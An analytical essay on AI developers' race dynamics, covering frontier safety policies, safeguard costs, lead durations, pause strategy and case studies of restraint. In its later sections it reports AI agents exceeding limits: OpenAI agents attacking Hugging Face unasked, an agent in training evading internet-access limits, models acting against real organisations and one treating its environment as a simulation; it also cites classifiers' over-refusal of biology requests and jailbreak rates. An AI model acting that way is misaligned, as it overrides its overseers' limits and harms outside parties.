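Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this strategy a "race to the top". He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the aim is to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. He says in his second essay that this doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and to match responsible practices that attract talented staff. He also expects Anthropic's public analyses of the risks to help society oversee the industry.

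His main evidence is what happens when recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says this almost always works once a few have done it, and he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

This mechanism raises the benefit of adopting a safeguard, so it can work even when the safeguard isn't cheap. In the example above, a company that expects a cost of 6 will adopt the safeguard without any demonstration if better recruitment raises the benefit from 4 to 7. But the mechanism only works for practices that candidates can see and care about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they don't much care about, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

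Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's example also spurs rivals on towards superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead a race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he says the strategy works less powerfully from there. Mowshowitz also reproduces, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a reply from Amodei to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, saying the strategy is "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

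These statements are compatible if a company must be among the leaders, but not necessarily first, to have influence. Anthropic could then give up a lead over its closest rival and keep most of its influence. Nobody has measured how quickly that influence declines as a company falls behind.

### From one company's policy to law

The best-documented case is the frontier safety policy. In this document, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and companies adopted it in the following order:

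| Date | Event | Companies with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise policies at a summit in Seoul | 3 |
| March 2025 | METR counts the published policies | 12 |
| July 2025 | The European Union (EU) publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | 12 |
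| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | 12 |

The UK government and South Korea secured the Seoul promises, which included not developing or deploying a model if its risks could not be sufficiently reduced. Four more companies signed later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

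Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. SB 53, a law passed the next year, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

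Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that, among other things, defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the developer's model has not reached.

So a practice that one company adopted voluntarily became part of the law in two large markets within about two years. But both sets of rules leave developers considerable freedom to decide how strict their frameworks are.

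### Imitation or common pressure?

Anthropic credits its own example for the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it did not come up with the idea alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Anthropic developed its policy with METR, which published a broader proposal for such policies later the same month. If Anthropic had declined to adopt a policy, METR might have persuaded another company to go first.

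Governments were also pressing for safety policies. In October 2023, after Anthropic published its policy but before OpenAI did, the UK government asked leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and issued guidance on what the policies should contain. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul.

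METR counted 12 policies in March 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found only 12 developers with a policy in September 2026. If developers had adopted policies mainly because other companies had, more should have followed as evidence accumulated that such policies were manageable. Instead, the spread stopped soon after the Seoul deadline. All 12 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which also suggests that the commitments mattered, although companies that already intended to publish a policy may have been more willing to sign.

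Anthropic's example may have influenced the governments too. It is easier to ask 16 companies for a kind of policy that two of their competitors already have. The Seoul commitments also resemble the earlier policies, which link test results to the safeguards a developer must have before it continues. Anthropic and METR probably supplied much of the design and made it available earlier, while governments brought about most of the adoptions. Anthropic also lobbied for some of the legislation. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

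### What the followers copied

The policies look broadly alike. According to METR, all 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine define capability thresholds. Only seven say that the developer will try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it, although a test that underestimates those abilities can make every later safeguard useless.

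The details differ much more. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 policies address accountability in some way, but often with little substance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven policies scored zero on internal audit.

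Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. In governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. These practices need little new science, and at least one company had already committed to each of them, but most had not followed. Even Anthropic's overall score was 20 points below that 54%, so it had not adopted all of its rivals' better practices either.

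That is considerable evidence that showing a safeguard is feasible isn't enough to make other developers adopt it. However, the scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. SaferAI also based the criteria on a framework that some of its staff helped write. And few companies in such a young industry could be expected to meet the standards of nuclear power.

Companies may also find cheap, visible commitments easier to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their model weights.

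Developers may not copy a practice even when it is easy to adopt, though. Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision, showing each change to the text. A company that has both versions can produce one with almost no effort. In the collection of policies that Zhu studied, no other developer had published one, and xAI had released four revisions without explaining what had changed. But Anthropic's first marked-up comparison came out only in February 2026, so its rivals have had little time to copy the practice.

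Developers have often revised their policies to make them less demanding. Zhu traced changes across 12 pairs of successive versions and found that 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, which raises the 75% figure somewhat. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification, and no second person classified the changes independently.

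The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Its evaluators said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute fears that these changes will pressure other companies to lower their standards too, according to South Korean journalist 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026). No company received an A in any category, including safety frameworks, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes.

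The law only partly prevents this. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not a list of the changes. A developer can also keep its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin criticises the compliance framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

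### A safeguard that became cheaper

Technical safeguards are a better test of the feasibility argument, because a developer can measure some of their drawbacks. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI systems that check conversations with a model and block dangerous ones, such as those where a user asks for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and trains the classifiers on many examples of each generated by a language model.

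Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of users' ordinary requests. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of attempts that got past the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

In January 2026 Anthropic announced a cheaper version. It screens every conversation with a simple check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. According to Anthropic, it adds about 1% to computing costs and wrongly refuses about 0.05% of requests. For a company that spends $100 million a year running its models, the added cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million.

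Other developers now use similar safeguards. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in April 2025, describes a separate AI monitor that looks for requests related to biological and chemical weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses checks of internal activity to detect misuse of Gemini, its main AI model.

The timing makes it hard to credit Anthropic's example for the other companies' safeguards. OpenAI introduced its monitor three months after Anthropic published its first classifier results, but a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with these classifiers under its safety policy. Google DeepMind published its paper within weeks of Anthropic's version that needs less computing power. All three companies were building models that might soon help people make weapons, so they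 had reason to develop similar defences anyway. Published research probably saved them some work, but nobody has shown how much.

The demonstration is also less useful to companies that let users download their models, because those users can run the models without the developer's classifiers. Mistral, which releases its models this way, told the news agency AFP that the Future of Life Institute's criteria didn't suit its approach.

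Even for companies that run their own models, safeguards have drawbacks beyond the computing power they use. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says that Anthropic's biological safeguards still block many legitimate requests, because the company wants to let almost no dangerous ones through. Biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is, and competitors sometimes advertise that their own models are more permissive.

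A low overall refusal rate can hide this problem. Suppose one request in 200 concerns advanced biology, and all the wrongful refusals are among them. If the model wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, it wrongly refuses 10% of those about advanced biology. A biology company might well choose another supplier for that reason.

Rivals can therefore copy the classifiers and set them less strictly. Anthropic has shown that the classifiers need little computing power, but its strict settings still lose it customers. Better classifiers could reduce that loss by making fewer mistakes. Until then, competitors will have a commercial reason not to match Anthropic's settings unless a common rule requires everyone to be equally strict.

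## What does a careful developer lose by falling behind, and what time can its lead buy?

A developer with strict safeguards loses some customers. A developer that stops training could lose its place among the leading companies. The usual argument against pausing alone is that less careful rivals would then build the most dangerous models. This argument assumes that the developer is more careful than its rivals, and that it would lose much of its ability to make AI safer if it fell behind.

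### The case against slowing alone

Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were moving so fast.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the first frontier safety policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, gave fuller reasons at the same time. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. If Anthropic stopped to raise the alarm, he expects that it would look deluded and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also expects that Anthropic would lose influence over policy, because an offer to call off a race is most credible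 when it comes from the leader.

A company may also become worried long before it can persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models gave novices little help with chemical and biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A developer that paused in May 2025 on the same grounds would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can yet describe them precisely.

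*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out another reason people give for racing, before criticising their position. Safety researchers need to study the most capable models, since results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. They may also need those models to help with the research, because AI systems could soon do much of it. A developer that falls behind has weaker models for both purposes.

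### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure of what a model can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By July 2026 the top place had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model had held it for about seven weeks.

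These figures are for individual models, so a company that replaced its own best model led for longer than seven weeks. They also leave out unreleased models. The margins are small. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty ranges of all four scores overlap, so a company may not know whether it is ahead.

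Other competitors are further back. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months.

Suppose the leading developer stops completely, its rivals continue at the same speed, and it later resumes at its old speed. A pause would then change its position as follows:

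| Length of pause | Against a rival seven weeks behind | Against open-weight models four months behind | Against Chinese models seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks ahead | 4 months ahead | 7 months ahead |
| Six weeks | 1 week ahead | about 2½ months ahead | about 5½ months ahead |
| Three months | 6 weeks behind | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| One year | 10 months behind | 8 months behind | 5 months behind |

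A six-week pause uses up nearly all of a typical lead over the closest rival but only a fifth of the lead over Chinese models. After three months, the developer is no longer first but is still ahead of any model the public can download. After a year, it is behind its closest rival, the Chinese models and the best downloadable models.

The same pauses look smaller on Epoch AI's index, which Epoch says has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress adds less than 2 points, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. A year adds about 15, roughly the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released eleven months earlier.

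The table probably overstates how much a developer loses from a partial pause, since a developer that stops one large training run can continue its other research. It also doesn't account for imitation. Some followers copy the leader's methods or train their models on its outputs (distillation), so they would slow down too if the leader published and released less. But a developer that lost customers during a long pause would have less money for chips and might never regain its old speed.

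### First place or close behind?

A careful developer can keep most of what it fears losing without being first. For safety research, for example, a company six weeks behind can still study its own recent models, download open-weight ones and test its rivals' released models as a customer. But it can't look inside a rival's closed model, and it may learn of a new danger only after the leader has created it. That delay matters most if the leader isn't looking for the danger or won't report it.

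Customers don't seem to insist on the highest score either. OpenAI's best released models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's in the spring of 2026. Yet Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by August, largely from coding and related work, according to the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They add that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the same tasks. A developer that fell four months behind would therefore be selling something its customers could download and run themselves. That would probably hurt its revenue far more than slipping to second or third.

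The effect on staff is harder to judge. Karnofsky expects a pause to help rivals recruit, while Amodei says people have chosen Anthropic because of its responsible practices, but neither gives figures. Both could be right, since some researchers want to work on the most capable models and others care more about how a company behaves.

A company seems to need to be competitive to influence policy. Karnofsky reports that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and that they find it much easier to require something companies already do. A company in third place can show that a developer can adopt a practice and stay competitive, but if it drops out of contention, its example may suggest the opposite. The offer to call off the race also has to come from a company that could still win, which includes one that is level with its rivals.

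A careful developer that falls out of first place does lose control over the pace of development. Only the leader decides when to build the next, more dangerous model, and a careful company in second place can't stop a careless one from building it. But a new model has taken the lead about every seven weeks, so no company has kept that control for long.

Coming second would be much worse if the winner could dominate everyone else. Many people who want their country to win the race expect winning to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would give a country that much power. In their example, a country whose AI is at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture.

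A common reply is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems improve themselves. The paper answers that such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control of the AI, and a leader that lost control wouldn't dominate anyone. It adds that a state may be able to steal the leader's model. A lead is less useful if a rival can get every advance this way. Most estimates put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could withstand a determined attack by a major state.

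A careful developer seems to lose fairly little by giving up first place and much more by falling several months behind. That leaves room for a pause of a few weeks, perhaps up to three months, but not for stopping alone for a year. This conclusion is weaker if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a six-week delay could then mean a large gap in capability.

### When to spend the lead

Each pause uses up part of a developer's lead. A company that is three months ahead can pause for six weeks now and six weeks later, but it then has no lead left unless it moves faster than its rivals again. The developer therefore has to judge when a pause would do the most good.

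One view is that a developer should wait to pause until it is as close to dangerous AI as it can get, and then do the safety work. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), describes this view without endorsing it. By then the developer has the models it most needs to understand, and those models can help with the research. If they tripled the output of its safety researchers, a six-week pause would produce the same amount of research as eighteen weeks of work today. The danger may also be greatest near the end, as in Gan's model.

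Using up the lead early could also make later caution harder. Some opponents of an American pause argue that it would shrink the lead over China, so neither country would have time for precautions when they mattered most. China might instead slow down because it felt less threatened or could no longer copy American models. Those who want to save the lead reply that copying matters most early on, so China would slow down mainly when speed is least dangerous.

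But a developer can't count on keeping its lead until a decisive moment. If the top place continues to change hands every seven weeks, a company that saves its lead for next year will probably have lost it by then. Saving it still has some value, because the company will be six weeks closer to the front than if it had paused.

The developer might not recognise that moment either. Anthropic's trial left the company unsure whether its own models were dangerous, and a company that waits for clear proof could wait too long. The argument for waiting to stop also applies every month, because next month's models will always be more useful for research than today's. A developer that follows this argument consistently never stops. Continuing also becomes more tempting as it gets closer to the prize.

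Restraint may also take practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Joe Carlsmith's simple model, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that existing safety methods can handle. Tests can warn a developer that its AI is about to leave this range, but the warning is of little use unless the developer can stop. They argue that racing weakens the ability to stop, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint, and so makes much of safety research less valuable.

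Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safeguards suggests why practicing a pause could help. Making Claude resist misuse required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, including those that run its systems and those that handle customer complaints. He credits the company's safety policy with getting them to work together. A pause would probably need at least as much coordination, and a company that had never tried one would have to learn how during an emergency. An early pause also gives rivals and governments some reason to believe a later promise to stop.

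Some of the work doesn't need frontier models. Passing laws, negotiating with other countries and preparing institutions all take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. For these purposes, a year of preparation now may be worth more than a few weeks at the end. Slower development also gives researchers more time to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do this.

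A developer can use part of its lead without stopping training, by limiting access to a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix them before its public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests AI found many of them, though it doesn't show how many Mythos found.

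This time is valuable to defenders because similar abilities soon become available to everyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. That month, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A careful leader can give defenders a few months' head start, but defenders lose it if a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone first.

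### Is it an arms race?

Grace thinks people assume too quickly that AI development is an arms race. In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs a player 1, and a player who builds more than the other takes 10 from them. She then changes the game so that building AI might destroy everything both players have. The table shows a player's payoff in each case:

| | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
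|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Without a risk of destruction, building is always better, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If destruction is certain, building is always worse, whatever the rival plans. At a 50% risk, each player does best to copy the other. Her payoffs imply that the game is an arms race below a 45% risk and that nobody should build above 90%. Between those levels, holding back makes sense only for a player who trusts the other to do the same.

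This gives only limited support to the case for restraint. At a 50% risk, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. With these payoffs, a developer that puts the risk at 10% is still in an arms race. But Grace invented the payoffs as an illustration, and a developer that considered extinction far worse than losing the race would hold back at a much lower risk.

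She also built a spreadsheet in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and an AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the careful developer puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work.

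Losing in this way is still the careful developer's best choice. It removes about half of the combined 14% risk, or 7 percentage points. The rival's 5% chance of making poor use of a safe AI offsets about 2.5 points of that reduction, because its AI is only halfway to being safe. The result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival ignored all of it, the careful developer would lose the race and achieve nothing. A developer that falls behind therefore has good reason to publish its safety work and make it easy for others to adopt.

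Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin with a prisoner's dilemma, but change two of the payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 0 if it alone holds back. If both race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race is so dangerous. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because a lead may not be decisive, so it gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

These payoffs alone still don't favour restraint, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The paper's argument also depends on its claim that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If a rival would certainly race against a racing opponent, the paper's numbers make holding back worthwhile when the chance that the rival responds by holding back too is more than one in three.

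*Against racing to AGI* considers such an effect likely, because a country that races convinces its opponents that they have to race too. The paper takes no position on how to deal with an opponent that is certain to race regardless, a case it considers unrealistic. Karnofsky thinks some AI companies would respond to a pause by pressing their advantage. The two views are compatible, because the paper dates from 2025 and is mainly about states, while Karnofsky was writing about companies in early 2026. How rivals would respond to a developer's restraint depends on which companies are close behind it.

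### Which developer is the careful one?

Any developer can believe that it is the careful one. In TIME, Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross safely by walking slowly. But one person decides to sprint, despite the risk of breaking the ice, because Bob would sprint less carefully. Bob can reason the same way. If four companies each stay in the race because they think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong.

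The company leaders and staff who make this judgement usually own shares in their company, so believing the world is safer with it in front gives them a reason to do what also makes them richer. The belief may still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

A developer that is right to think it is more careful than its rival may not stay that way, because care depends partly on speed. Suppose a company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe at the pace it prefers, while its rival runs a 20% risk, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the company has to go faster to stay in front, and its own risk rises to 17%, the gap shrinks to 3 points and its lead is worth much less than it thought.

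Staying in front can also make rivals more dangerous, because they may cut testing to catch up and can copy what the leader has shown to be possible. If this pressure raised the rival's risk from 20% to 24%, the care gap would widen to 7 points and the lead would seem more valuable, even though both companies had become less safe. A developer should therefore compare the risk if it stays in front with the risk if it doesn't, accounting for how its rivals would behave in each case.

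Competition doesn't remove every difference between companies, though. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still commits to certain protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. These safeguards limit some kinds of harm even when a company develops models at full speed, but they give less assurance about dangers that grow with speed, such as a model whose behaviour nobody has had time to understand.

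Karnofsky admits Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He gives this as a reason not to make Anthropic's conduct depend on theirs. But this uncertainty also weakens the argument for staying ahead of them, which assumes they are less careful.

Better evidence would come from outsiders who could run the same checks on several leading developers. They could test each company's unreleased models, try to break into its systems and measure how much computing power its safety researchers actually get. Records of past decisions would help too, such as how long each company tested its models before using them internally, and how often a bad result delayed a release.

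Decisions where safety required a large sacrifice reveal the most about a developer's commitment to it. A company that has only adopted safeguards requiring little sacrifice may give up on the more demanding ones as soon as a rival gets close. If a developer says it needs to be in front so that it can slow down when it matters, it should be able to name the test results that would make it stop and the work it would do with the time. Its claim would be more believable if it had already given up part of a lead to do such work.

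## What happened when AI developers held back?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly given up time or revenue for safety, and what happened next is the most direct evidence of how rivals respond. In every case, it is hard to separate the effect of one company's restraint from everything else happening in the industry.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay cost it little revenue. It mainly gave up openness, which other researchers valued. Some of them accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

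About six months after OpenAI first withheld its model, on 22 August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one of the same size. They said it would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI withheld its own model for another eleven weeks, although people could already get a comparable one elsewhere.

OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 persuaded at least one person to follow its example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Google also kept back its chatbot Meena in January 2020 while it considered the risks. But companies soon also had a commercial reason for secrecy. OpenAI began selling access to its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, and it could not have charged as much for a model that anyone could download. Later secrecy is therefore poor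 evidence that GPT-2 set a norm.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably prevented little harm, because the model turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, entering late into a market it might have created if it had released the model earlier.

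No rival held back in return. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic before they launched ChatGPT. If those rumours hurried them, holding back put Anthropic at a disadvantage while OpenAI acted as if Anthropic were about to release. A public promise to wait might have reassured OpenAI or shown it that the market was open.

If releasing Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT did, Anthropic delayed that rush by perhaps half a year, but it is unclear how much the extra time helped. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By that reasoning, extra time in 2022 was even less useful for safety research, though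 governments could still have used it to prepare. Caution also may not have been Anthropic's only reason to wait, since it was a small company that may not have been ready to serve millions of users.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Of Anthropic's known delays, the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use at first, may have set the company back the most. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay was nearly three times as long as the one Anthropic announced in November.

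Rivals later limited some comparable models. In September OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

These limits resemble the ones Anthropic announced in April and came at least five months later. But OpenAI had already begun to treat its models as a high cyber risk in February, before Mythos was public. All three companies also had reason to fear being blamed for a serious attack. Anthropic's example may have made a limited release easier to explain to customers, but OpenAI might well have chosen one anyway.

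By October, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had some similar abilities. But the purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic's partners time to repair their software, and they had gained some months to do so. The delay could therefore succeed even though others caught up.

### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a step Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million and possibly much more business with other military suppliers.

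OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Google's successors on Project Maven had months to take over, but this replacement was almost immediate because OpenAI already had a model that could do similar work.

It may not have been complete, because OpenAI said its contract contained the same two limits. A few days later, after criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance. Altman, its chief executive, admitted the company should not have rushed the announcement. Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to the two limits, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to accept a contract without them. How much the limits restrict the military depends on how the Pentagon interprets them, and OpenAI agreed to terms that Anthropic had considered too weak.

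Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. A company that expects such a response from consumers will find it easier to turn down a government, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic refused for the publicity.

### The pauses of August

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei later wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

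OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Within a fortnight, at the end of the month, Anthropic said that it had also paused some of its riskier training. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but there are at least two other possible explanations. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the employees' letter calling for a slower pace. Anthropic may also have paused because it had discovered that its models had taken actions against real organisations during tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had kept treating its environment as a simulation.

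Anthropic had its own incidents to investigate, so it had good reason to pause even if OpenAI had carried on. Both companies asked METR for an outside review. Fortune quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act next time before they lost control of anything.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

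The same weekend, Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would take the same step. This is the fastest response in the record and the clearest case of a rival matching a specific commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the call for a slower pace, but expressing support is much easier than letting evaluators into xAI. Seventeen days later, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

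The commitment was relatively easy to match. A company that works with evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can still train and sell models. OpenAI was also already familiar with the idea, having worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. And after the summer's incidents, refusing would have looked bad.

The access is still useful. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and found that the company's progress had doubled in speed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. A company that only wanted good publicity would not have welcomed that headline. Amodei says Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by late November.

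### OpenAI's September pause

Later in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. It had found that an agent in training had got around the limits on its internet access. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but gave no figure.

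Its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models on 9 November. Google released four versions of Gemini that autumn, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said people were quick to switch to a product that worked better, according to موريس in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. Neon, released in November, set daily records for use in Google's coding tool and its Gemini app, although Kavukcuoglu would not give the number of users.

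Google and Anthropic would probably have released much the same models at about the same time if OpenAI had never paused. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI made the pause public, and Kavukcuoglu attributes Google's recovery to investments the company chose six or seven months earlier. But OpenAI's customers had newer alternatives during the pause, so OpenAI could lose business even if no rival sped up.

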